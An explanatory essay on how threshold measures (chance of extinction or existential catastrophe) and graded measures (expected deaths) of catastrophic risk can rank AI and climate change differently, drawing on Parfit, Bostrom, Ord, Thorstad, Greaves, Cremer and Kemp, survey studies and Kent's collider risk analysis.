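# Threshold and graded measures of catastrophic risk: how each ranks AI and climate change

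## Two ways to measure a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on a scale that few disasters in history have reached, such as hundreds of millions of deaths or human extinction. There are two common ways to compare the size of such risks. A threshold measure takes the probability that a disaster crosses a stated line, most often human extinction, and ignores any harm short of it. A graded measure adds up the harm a danger may do at every scale, usually in deaths or as a share of the world population. The two measures can rank artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change in opposite orders. The choice of measure matters outside academic research because money, legislation and diplomatic time tend to go to whichever risk ranks first.

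In September 2026 the New York Times published an article by Chico Harlan on whether AI had overtaken climate change as a danger to humanity. In a Malaysian reprint, The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), the editors introduced both dangers as human-caused and frightening, and said one had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". Harlan quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival. Ord thinks AI is the bigger risk to that survival. Harlan contrasts this with the view of Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara. She had complained in writing the week before that AI was taking up everyone's attention, while climate change was the more tangible danger and was already killing people. She cited the summer's deadly heat waves in Europe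 and the collapse of a glacier in Nepal.

Ord and Stokes could both be right, because they answer different questions. Ord compares only outcomes that end humanity, which excludes a heat wave however many people it kills. Stokes counts people who have died. She does call climate change an existential threat, a term Ord's field reserves for extinction and equally final losses, but her evidence concerns deaths on a much smaller scale. Breakthrough Journal's *About Last Summer*, an opinion essay critical of the climate movement, puts the excess deaths from the European heat at somewhat over 30,000 and those from the Himalayan flood in the thousands. Together these are roughly four in every million people alive, far too few to threaten the species. The essay accepts that climate change has real human costs but flatly denies that it will bring extinction or the collapse of society, so a person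 can agree with Stokes about the deaths and still agree with Ord about the end of humanity.

People who worry about AI seldom argue with people who worry about climate change. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) describes two apocalyptic moods found in almost entirely separate groups of scientifically literate people, and he finds the lack of contact peculiar. This may be partly why the difference in measures so rarely comes up. Still, the two causes compete. Harlan reports that climate advocates now have to fight for limited political attention. He expected Presidents Xi and Trump to discuss AI safety when they met in Washington that week, and thought climate change was unlikely to be on their agenda.

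### Loss, lines and curves

Both measures start from the same quantity. Let L be the loss, counted in deaths, that a hazard causes over a stated period, such as the coming century. L should include only deaths that would not have happened without the hazard, which can be hard to establish. Breakthrough Journal notes that Europe's 2003 heat wave killed 70,000 people or more, but warming is responsible for only part of such a toll. Because nobody knows L in advance, an analyst can only give a set of possible values with a probability for each.

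A threshold measure is the probability that the loss L reaches a chosen level T, or P(L ≥ T). If T is one billion, a loss of 999 million does not count, and a loss of five billion counts the same as a loss of one billion.

A graded measure gives every possible loss L a score g(L), with larger losses scoring higher, and averages the scores weighted by their probabilities. This average is the expected value, written E[g(L)]. In the simplest case, g(L) = L, so each death adds the same amount however many others die, and the measure is the expected number of deaths.

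A threshold is a special case of this. Choose a g that stays at 0 for every loss below T, jumps to 1 at T, and stays there. The expected value is

E[g(L)] = 1 × P(L ≥ T) + 0 × P(L < T) = P(L ≥ T),

which is the threshold measure again. Someone who ranks dangers by the chance of extinction has therefore chosen a g like everybody else, one that is flat up to the last step. The choice may be a good one, but it needs a defence, just as the choice to count every death equally does.

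An exceedance curve shows how the two kinds of measure are related. It plots the probability that a loss will be at least a given size, for every possible size. The curve never rises as the size increases, because any event that kills a billion people also kills at least a hundred million. A threshold measure is the height of the curve at one chosen size, while expected deaths, a graded measure, are the area under the whole curve.

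Between these lies the staircase. An analyst can divide losses into severity bands, each with a lower limit, and let the score go up by some amount at each limit. With limits T₁, T₂ and so on, and step heights c₁, c₂ and so on, the graded measure works out as

E[g(L)] = c₁ × P(L ≥ T₁) + c₂ × P(L ≥ T₂) + …

This is a weighted sum of threshold measures. With one step it is a pure threshold, and with many small, equal steps it approaches expected deaths. Much of the disagreement over how to measure catastrophe is about where to put the steps and how high to make each one.

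### The lines in use

The highest threshold is human extinction. Measured in deaths, it equals the world population or very slightly less, because a disaster need not kill the last person directly. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

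Writers on existential risk usually use a wider threshold that includes both extinction and any other loss from which humanity never recovers. ÓhÉigeartaigh traces the definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted a risk as existential if it could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three such endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over civilisation's future.

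This wider line does not correspond to any number of deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that permanent disempowerment might leave everyone alive and even prosperous, in which case L is zero although the catastrophe is total. They also hold that a civilisation-scale disaster is not existential if humans survive, can restore what they need, and keep or regain control of their own affairs. A war that killed half the world's population would therefore score zero on this measure if a full recovery followed. The measure is the probability of a permanent loss, which an exceedance curve drawn in deaths cannot supply without a further claim about which death tolls would mean permanent loss.

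The reason for treating extinction as a separate threshold comes partly from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who taught Ord. According to The New York Review of Books, Parfit held that the last 1 percent of deaths would be by far the worst because they would destroy the entire human future.

Two lower thresholds are also in use, both for what is called a global catastrophe. The Global Challenges Foundation, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, sets its threshold at 10 percent of the world population, which is 820 million people if the population is 8.2 billion. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed a far lower one, 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 17.4 million to 100 million people, or between 1 and 5 percent of those then alive, so it was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but not by the 10 percent one.

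Some forecasts fall between thresholds, which makes it hard to avoid choosing one. The climate writer Bill McKibben, in *A human environmentalism*, reports that Bill Gates thinks it would be "pretty hard" for AI to kill everyone, and that Gates's best guess is a billion deaths. Taken literally, that toll is far beyond anything Stokes describes and exceeds the 10 percent threshold, but it would not count toward the probability of extinction.

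Other figures have no clear threshold. *Our house is on fire*, a newsletter by Bhattacharya and Bera that the Indian newspaper Mint ran in September 2026, gives a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI could destabilise human civilisation, and even end all human life, in about a decade. Bhattacharya and Bera call the mathematical basis of these odds unscientific. Better mathematics would not fix a second problem, which is that the figure combines two different losses. If the probability of destabilised civilisation counts everything at least that bad, it cannot be smaller than the probability of extinction and is very likely a good deal larger. A reader who takes the figure as the chance of extinction will therefore come away with a quite different belief from one who takes it as the chance of severe disorder.

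### Two invented hazards

This example shows how much the choice of measure can change a ranking. It uses two invented hazards, A and B, in a world of 8.2 billion people. Their numbers are not estimates for AI or climate change.

Hazard A has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise does no harm. Hazard B cannot cause extinction, but it has a 10 percent chance of killing 1 billion people, a 40 percent chance of killing 100 million, and a 50 percent chance of killing nobody.

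For A, expected deaths are 0.01 × 8.2 billion, or 82 million. For B, they are 0.10 × 1 billion plus 0.40 × 100 million, or 140 million.

| Measure | Hazard A | Hazard B | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 0% | A |
| Chance of killing at least 10% of the population (820 million) | 1% | 10% | B |
| Chance of killing at least 10 million | 1% | 50% | B |
| Expected deaths | 82 million | 140 million | B |

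Two people could agree on every probability here and still disagree about which hazard deserves attention first, and further study of A or B would not resolve that disagreement.

The table leaves out unrecoverable collapse because the example does not specify how often the loss of a billion people would lead to it. If it did so more than one time in ten, B's chance of an existential catastrophe would exceed 1 percent, and B would rank higher on that measure too, even though it cannot kill everyone.

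Two of the three thresholds in the table favour B, so threshold measures do not always favour A. B leads at any threshold up to 1 billion deaths, and A leads at any higher one. One billion is about 12 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people, so raising the definition of a global catastrophe from 10 percent of the population to 15 percent would reverse the ranking. Nothing in the idea of a global catastrophe seems to favour 10 percent over 15, and it would be odd for a decision about public money to depend on that difference. This is a weakness of thresholds set at round numbers. It affects extinction less, because the line between some survivors and none was not chosen for convenience.

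Graded measures can also disagree with one another. If an analyst squares each loss, so that a disaster ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, A leads by more than six to one. Squaring is a strong assumption, but A also leads under much weaker ones. At a power of about 1.2, where a disaster ten times as large counts roughly sixteen times as much, the two hazards are almost exactly level, and any higher power puts A ahead.

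The same reversal occurs if a graded measure counts deaths but gives extinction extra weight for the future generations who would never exist. Hazard A, with its 1 percent chance of extinction, ties with B if extinction counts as 14 billion deaths, since 1 percent of 14 billion is 140 million. That is 5.8 billion, or about 70 percent, more than the number of people actually killed. Anyone who gives the loss of the human future more weight than this will rank A first without needing a threshold, while anyone who gives it little or no weight will rank B first. A higher chance of extinction could also reverse the ranking. With each death counting once, A ranks above B if its chance of killing everyone is above about 1.7 percent instead of 1 percent. Experts who are guessing at such a probability could easily and honestly disagree by that much.

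All these reversals depend on the exceedance curves of A and B crossing. B's curve is higher for losses up to a billion, and A's is higher beyond that. If one hazard's curve had been higher at every size of loss, that hazard would have ranked first on every threshold measure and on every graded measure, for any choice of g.

The two kinds of measure can rank AI and climate change the same way, and one recent assessment puts AI ahead on a version of each. *Living in the era of the polycrisis* (Bhattacharya and Bera) reports that a commission of the medical journal The Lancet placed AI among the threats that can cause human extinction and climate change one tier below. The commission also scored AI higher in years of healthy life lost. However, each score is the gap between a plausible best case and a plausible worst case. It involves no probabilities, so it is not an expected loss, and a hazard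 with a terrible but very unlikely worst case will score high.

It is uncertain whether the real curves cross, because the probabilities of both very large and middling losses are uncertain. Katherine Richardson, a University of Copenhagen professor whom Harlan also interviewed, says that nobody knows whether people could thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer, and warns that humanity might lose control of the process. If she is right to worry, climate change has some chance of causing the very large losses that Ord associates mainly with AI. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Harlan that AI could also cause a gradual disaster, as people automate one process after another until the whole system runs itself and then something goes wrong. Such a failure might stop well short of extinction, in which case AI would also contribute to the middling losses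 that an extinction threshold leaves out.

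## The case for a threshold at permanent, total loss

People who rank dangers by their chance of causing an existential catastrophe think such a catastrophe would be so much worse than a smaller disaster that the smaller loss is negligible by comparison. Their measure scores smaller disasters at zero, but they still think those disasters matter. Their case depends on how many times worse an existential catastrophe would be, and most objections argue that this factor is smaller than they claim.

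### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before it. He asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the war with survivors, or between that war and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first difference, but he thought the second was far greater.

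If only deaths counted, Parfit would be wrong. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the first step kills about 8.1 billion and the second kills the remaining 82 million, so the first is 99 times as large. Parfit's answer depends on the people who would come afterwards. The 82 million survivors could have children and rebuild, but a war that killed everyone would leave no descendants. If each life that never happens counts as much as a death, the second step is the larger loss once the survivors would have had about 8 billion descendants.

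Other writers on nuclear war reasoned in the same way. McMahan (1986) objected that the question of whether it was better to be red or dead was too narrow, perhaps above all because it left out the effects of a nuclear war on future generations. It is much less clear how much worse the loss of those generations makes extinction. Matthew Rendall, writing on population ethics, cites an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99 percent. He also cites Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and called the figure very conservative. By Posner's figure, extinction is only sixty times as bad as the $10 trillion in damage that Bostrom and Ćirković call a global catastrophe, so an analyst would have to count both. If extinction is instead a million times worse than killing 99 percent, even a war that killed 8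 billion people and left some survivors would be negligible by comparison.

### Bostrom's rule and Ord's reasons

Bostrom defines existential risk to cover permanent losses of potential as well as extinction. From this definition he drew a rule of thumb that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, in which MacAskill and Assadi argue against the rule, traces it to an earlier, blunter statement. Bostrom had written that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk.

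The rule is a threshold measure turned upside down, since the chance of an OK outcome is one minus the chance of an existential catastrophe. Suppose that futures without a catastrophe are worth V on average and that futures after one are worth roughly nothing. Then

expected value of the future = P(OK outcome) × V,

and anything that raises the probability raises the expected value in proportion. The rule works well if V is more or less fixed, and badly if people can do much to change it.

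Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023) quotes this definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of ways to define the term. The loss of that potential is Ord's first reason for treating these risks separately. His second, in *The Precipice*, is that humanity gets no second try. Societies usually become safer by trial and error. After an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and engineers build the next one differently. Nobody can learn from extinction, so the precautions have to work the first time. This second reason holds even if the future is fairly short. It supports early action, but it does not by itself justify scoring smaller disasters at zero, since the people who die in a famine get no second try either.

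### The arithmetic

If the future would hold N people, and some policy lowers the chance of extinction by p, the policy saves pN lives in expectation. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out Bostrom's version of this sum before criticising it. One billion people live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (p = 10⁻⁸) is then worth

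10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. Bostrom considered this scenario conservative. Thorstad also reports figures from Greaves and MacAskill that run from 10¹⁴ lives, for a humanity that stays on Earth for a million years, to 10³⁶ for one that settles the Milky Way.

A catastrophe can kill at most 8.2 billion people in the present generation. If N is 10¹⁶, lowering the chance of extinction by less than one in a million is worth as much as saving all of them for certain. In the previous section's hypothetical example, Hazard A, with its 1 percent chance of killing everyone, now has an expected loss of 10¹⁴ lives, about 700,000 times Hazard B's expected toll of 140 million.

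On these figures, B would matter mainly because of any slight chance that it led to extinction. A one-in-a-million chance would mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives, about seventy times B's direct toll. People who hold this view can therefore worry a great deal about wars and pandemics while still ranking them only by the probability of extinction. They are actually using a graded measure that adds up present and future lives. The threshold is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer as long as N is enormous.

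### Whether other people agree with Parfit

Parfit guessed how most people would answer. Schubert, Caviola and Faber put a version of his comparison to members of the British and American public, Oxford students, and people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause (*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 2019). They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll of the lesser one from 99 to 80 percent so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. In nearly every group, a large majority ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those participants then said which step was greater, the one from no catastrophe to the lesser catastrophe or the one from there to extinction.

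The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. One version concerned zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing anyone. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe but not from extinction. In the last, they told participants that humanity, unless it died out, would go on for a very long time in a world better than today's in every conceivable way. The table gives the share who judged the step to extinction as the greater one.

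| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very long, very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

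Parfit guessed correctly that most people would disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and overlook the long term. The results for the zebra and sterilisation versions fit that explanation, although the American result for sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance. The reminder, which gave the main reason for Parfit's view, roughly doubled the share who agreed with him, but half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed. Clear majorities of the public and the students agreed only when the question told them to assume a long and excellent future, which a sceptic would dispute. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 percent called human extinction bad, and those who expected a better future thought it worse. On average, respondents expected the future to be about as good as the present.

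People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to side with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that careful thought favours his answer, but it is weak evidence. The near-unanimity in the last column is even weaker evidence, because the researchers recruited that group through a newsletter and social media groups for people who already cared about the subject.

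A later set of surveys asked how much priority the public would give to preventing extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two-thirds of their American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. Asked about extinction risk on its own, 63 percent of one American sample agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample, asked to rank eight issues, placed it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

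The median American put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, but said it would have to reach 30 percent before preventing it should come first. In China the two figures were 15 and 40 percent. Anyone who accepted Bostrom's arithmetic would put prevention first at far lower odds. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by stakes did not change participants' priorities. Coleman and colleagues ran these surveys between July 2022 and March 2024, and the public argument over AI has grown much louder since, so the results may not reflect current opinion. They suggest that a government ranking risks by extinction alone would be using a measure most of its citizens do not share, though they cannot show whether Parfit was right.

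### If later centuries are dangerous too

N is the number of people who would live if nothing else went wrong. Thorstad objects that something else may well go wrong. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The chance of surviving n centuries is then (1 − r)ⁿ, and adding these chances over all future centuries gives the expected number that humanity survives:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

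When the risk per century, r, is small, the expected future is close to 1/r centuries. At a risk of 20 percent, it is four centuries. At 1 percent it is 99, and at 0.1 percent about a thousand. Bostrom's scenario lasts ten million centuries. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below roughly two in a million per century. Many of the people most worried about existential risk estimate this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

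This changes the value of reducing the risk. If people today can lower only their own century's risk, and v people live in each century, then surviving this century is worth v/r lives in expectation. A reduction of p is worth pv/r lives instead of pN. With Bostrom's population of one billion and his p of 10⁻⁸, that is 50 lives if r is 20 percent and 1,000 lives if r is 1 percent, compared with his own figure of 100 million.

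Under the formula, removing all of this century's risk (p = r) saves v lives, one century's worth, however high that risk was. Thorstad also points out that the more dangerous the future is in general, the less removing any one danger is worth. People who seek support by arguing that humanity is in great peril may therefore be weakening their own case.

Thorstad applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its current level. On their most favourable assumptions, each year of life saved would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad assumes a background risk of 20 percent and counts only the reduction in this century's risk, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. On their two less favourable models, the cost is at least $35,000. His benchmark for the best global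 health programmes is about $100.

Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay as large as assumed in these sums. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

Extinction is still a terrible loss after these corrections, but the enormous factor is gone. With 10 billion people in each century and a 20 percent risk, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives. Hazard A's expected loss is then 500 million lives, between three and four times B's toll instead of 700,000 times. On the Geruso and Spears projection, A leads by between two and three to one. At such ratios, the analyst can no longer ignore B's effect on the future. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that wars and famines in the coming decades could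 cost future generations a tenth or a hundredth as many lives as extinction would. If B's worst outcome, a billion deaths, cost a tenth as many, B would move ahead of A. Losses below the threshold would then decide the ranking, so the threshold would no longer be a safe shortcut.

Defenders of the threshold reply that the risk may not be constant. The time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad associates with Ord, holds that humanity is passing through a dangerous period, after which the risk will fall permanently to a very low level. If it fell to one in a million per century, and 10 billion people lived in each century, survival would again be worth about 10¹⁶ lives. Even four more centuries at 20 percent risk each would leave a 41 percent chance of reaching the safer period, so the length of the dangerous period has a limited effect on this estimate.

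The fall in risk has to be very large, however, and it has to last. Thorstad doubts that it would last, because every later generation would have to keep up the effort while suffering only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe, and no earlier generation could punish it for failing. But even if the hypothesis has only one chance in a thousand of being true, survival is still worth at least 10¹³ lives in expectation, 200 times the 50 billion above. Nearly all of that value comes from a scenario that the person doing the calculation thinks improbable, and some philosophers reject decisions made on that basis. The deepest disagreement here seems to me to be whether a small chance of a very long future should count for so much, and better estimates of r would probably not settle it.

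### People who never exist

Another objection comes from person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist cannot be worse off, so N drops out of the sum. Extinction is then as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Parfit's second step shrinks to 82 million deaths, hazard A's expected loss goes back to 82 million, and B ranks first. Greaves, however, thinks that what such views imply about extinction is less clear than what follows from simply adding up everyone's welfare.

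Parfit's general reply to person-affecting views was that almost any large policy changes which couples meet and when they conceive, and therefore which people exist a century or two later. Suppose one energy policy leaves the world of 2200 hot and poor, though its inhabitants still have lives worth living. Under a different policy those people would never have existed, so a strict person-affecting view implies that the first policy did them no harm. Parfit thought this showed that morality needs principles about how well lives go, whoever lives them. Anyone who uses a strict person-affecting view to give extinction less weight also gives up much of the objection to climate damage in the distant future.

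A position between the two counts the welfare of everyone who will in fact exist, but treats adding happy people as neither good nor bad. It keeps the complaint about climate damage and drops the loss of N. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can state this position consistently, but many people may hold something like it. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

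Extinction may also be bad for reasons unrelated to how many people miss out on life, as some philosophers Greaves mentions have argued. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' surveys gave the loss of all human progress and the failure of a duty to protect future generations as some of their strongest reasons for thinking extinction bad. Such reasons can support a threshold at extinction without any estimate of N. But they do not establish how many deaths below the threshold would be as bad as crossing it, so they cannot show that those deaths should count for nothing.

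### If the future might be bad

Multiplying by N also assumes that future lives will be good on balance. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines what follows if nobody can tell whether they will be. It relies mainly on the poor record of long-range forecasting. Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political and economic predictions for twenty years, found that their accuracy fell toward chance for predictions about five years ahead. The usual estimates of N require the average life to remain good for millions of years or more.

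In the strongest version of the argument, good and bad futures of every size are equally likely and cancel out, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero. Reducing the risk of extinction is then worth roughly the number of people extinction would kill, multiplied by the reduction in risk. The person-affecting view gives the same result, and both remove the main reason for the threshold.

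Being ignorant of the future does not make the odds exactly even, though. Suppose there is a 51 percent chance of a future containing 10¹⁶ good lives and a 49 percent chance of an equally bad one. The expected value is 2 percent of 10¹⁶, or 200 trillion lives, which is more than 20,000 times the present population. The odds must be almost equal for the expected value to be small. But if they are reversed, preventing extinction would do as much expected harm. Greaves mentions some views that lean that way, such as moral theories that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, and the belief that humans damage other species so much that early extinction would be a net gain. A ranking that depends on guessing the odds to within two percentage points is of little use for setting a budget.

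Ord's point about a second try is a better answer. Survivors can find out whether the future is going well and change course if it is not, while extinction ends that chance. So even someone who has no idea whether the future will be good has a reason to avoid extinction. This reasoning depends on survivors being free to change course, which they might not be under a permanent dictatorship.

### Where the line falls

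Such a dictatorship is one reason Greaves thinks a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. Another is a war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level. A third is extreme climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. The third case is the most important for comparing AI with climate change, because it means climate change could count as an existential catastrophe without killing everyone.

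Greaves considers several wider definitions of existential catastrophe, which can classify the same event differently. She imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of ever being overthrown. If humanity's potential means the best future still possible, the dictatorship has not destroyed any of it, because a free and flourishing future remains possible. If an existential catastrophe is the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, the takeover qualifies as soon as it happens. If the test is how much value humanity ultimately loses, the takeover very probably qualifies, but nobody can be sure at the time.

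Permanence also affects what counts as an existential catastrophe. In another of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century whose lives are nothing but torture, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as in extinction, but Bostrom's definition would exclude the case because the damage to humanity's prospects is not permanent. Greaves leans towards defining existential catastrophe by expected value, though she allows that one might add a permanence condition to keep attention on realistic dangers. She thinks that definitions in terms of potential, properly understood, are equivalent to those in terms of expected value.

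Her definition still has to specify how large a fraction counts. She suggests 90 percent, and says that 50 would also be reasonable. If severe warming permanently destroyed 60 percent of the expected value of humanity's future, it would be an existential catastrophe under a 50 percent threshold but would score zero under a 90 percent threshold. A threshold at extinction largely avoids this arbitrary choice of number. Applying her wider definition also requires an analyst to estimate what fraction of the future each event would destroy, and that estimate is already a graded measure. Reporting only whether the event crossed the threshold discards most of that information.

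## The case for counting harm by share of the population

Counting the people an event would kill is much simpler than estimating what fraction of humanity's future it would destroy. Analysts often divide the toll by the number of people alive, which lets them compare disasters from different centuries. The 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5 percent of the people alive at the time, but the same toll would be about 0.2 to 1.2 percent of today's population. Dividing by population doesn't change the ranking of two hazards that threaten the same population, since it shrinks both tolls by the same factor.

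### Deaths that matter on every view

Most of the weight that Parfit and Bostrom give to extinction comes from people who do not exist yet. Philosophers disagree about whether those people should count, but they hardly disagree about people who are alive now. A utilitarian who counts all future welfare, a defender of a person-affecting view and someone who thinks mainly about rights would all call the deaths of a billion people a terrible loss. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of existential risk studies, cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, rather than because it would prevent billions of people from being born. She and Parfit disagree about why extinction is bad, but both would count its victims.

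Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives a more practical version of this reason. He grants that people have many values besides staying alive and often take risks for pleasure. He thinks public policy on risk counts lives because the value of staying alive is more widely shared and more strongly held than most others. A policy on extinction based on some other value would need a consensus on which value to use, and he sees no sign of one.

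This agreement is weaker support than it looks. Someone who values future generations agrees that present deaths matter but thinks a death count omits most of the loss from extinction. Giving those generations no weight is a moral position too. If two hazards were level on present deaths, few people would object to using the chance of extinction to break the tie. But when one hazard is worse for present deaths and the other is worse for the human future, as with hazards A and B, the agreement doesn't settle which should rank higher. People also disagree about how to count the living. A death count treats a child and a ninety-year-old alike, which someone who cares about years of life would reject.

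### Doing without a theory of potential

Cremer and Kemp object that the usual definitions of existential risk depend on a particular idea of a good future. In Bostrom's longer account, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years, without much new technology, would then belong in the same category as one that died out in a nuclear war next year. Most people would probably find it strange to class these outcomes together, since the war would kill 8.2 billion people and the other outcome would kill nobody.

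Ord's definition leaves open what humanity's long-term potential is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then settle the question in what he calls the Long Reflection, a patient collective discussion. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which dangers threaten our potential without some idea of what it is. They concede that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike would remove many good futures at once, but beyond such cases people's values differ. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a lost future, and it is unclear why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree.

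These definitions, like Greaves's, don't specify how large a loss must be, or how certain its permanence, before it counts, so two careful people could list different existential risks. Cremer and Kemp add that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate of an existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction, although he meant something much broader. Two people who forecast deaths may also disagree widely, but they are estimating the same quantity.

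This objection is strong against the wider existential threshold but weak against a threshold at extinction, because whether anybody is left alive is as factual a question as how many people died. Cremer and Kemp think it easier to agree on extinction risks than on existential ones, and they recommend studying the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of it. They do not recommend ranking dangers by expected deaths. They list reliance on expected value among the field's faults, and they would assess any hazard by how much it raises the overall likelihood of human extinction, including by indirect routes, which is a threshold measure. Their paper therefore supports one premise of the case for counting deaths, that the count needs no theory of potential, but does not draw the conclusion.

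### How far the evidence reaches

Researchers can study the Black Death and the 1918 influenza, but they have no past human extinction to study. Cremer and Kemp point out that working out how a hazard could kill everyone takes some speculation, and they write that a field searching for a single hazard able to do so "will end up writing science fiction". They think this need for speculation is why researchers often ranked AI above climate change, because there were few data to limit speculation about AI and far more about climate change.

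Better data make an estimate of a hazard more trustworthy without making the hazard larger. Ranking hazards only by past losses would impose a different and less defensible kind of threshold. A hazard that would end humanity the first time it happened can have no track record, so it would always score zero.

Ranking risks by expected deaths also requires speculation. *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?* (Spratt, 2026) quotes the Lancet Countdown's estimate of 546,000 heat-related deaths a year, with the warning that warming did not cause all of them. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a one-in-15,000 chance of extinction each year gives the same expected toll. To rank AI against heat, an analyst therefore has to judge whether AI's yearly chance of killing everyone is above or below one in 15,000, and past events cannot provide that number. The evidence about ordinary losses is better, but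 it settles the ranking only if the chance of extinction is very small, and people dispute whether it is.

### Expected deaths when everyone might die

People who favour the extinction threshold sometimes suspect that counting deaths understates the importance of extinction. Kent's paper is a good answer to them, because he used expected deaths to assess the risk of the world ending and was much more cautious than the scientists in charge.

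His subject was a particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States. Some people worried that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists looked for similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and stars do not turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. One group used such facts to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound".

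Kent multiplied that probability by the world population of the time:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

He then asked whether anyone would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. He thought clearly no one would, and guessed that most people would put the acceptable number below about ten. The other group's most conservative bound, one in 100,000, implied 60,000 expected deaths.

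Kent takes two assumptions from standard risk analysis. The first is that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. The second is that a society is averse to risk, so it regards a gamble as no better than its average result. Given both, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 for certain. For the risk to be negligible, the probability would have to be far below one in 6 billion. The leader of the panel that CERN, the European physics laboratory, had set up on the question told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the upper bound on the probability by the world's population. Kent cites this remark as a warning against automatically trusting scientists' judgement of risk.

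Kent also compared the bound with British rules on nuclear waste. Regulators expected the operators of a disposal site to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it fell below one in a million per year. He took about five deaths as typical of such accidents, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Extinction would kill 6 billion people, so the same standard allows a yearly extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁵. The collider's bound, at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, was about two million times higher.

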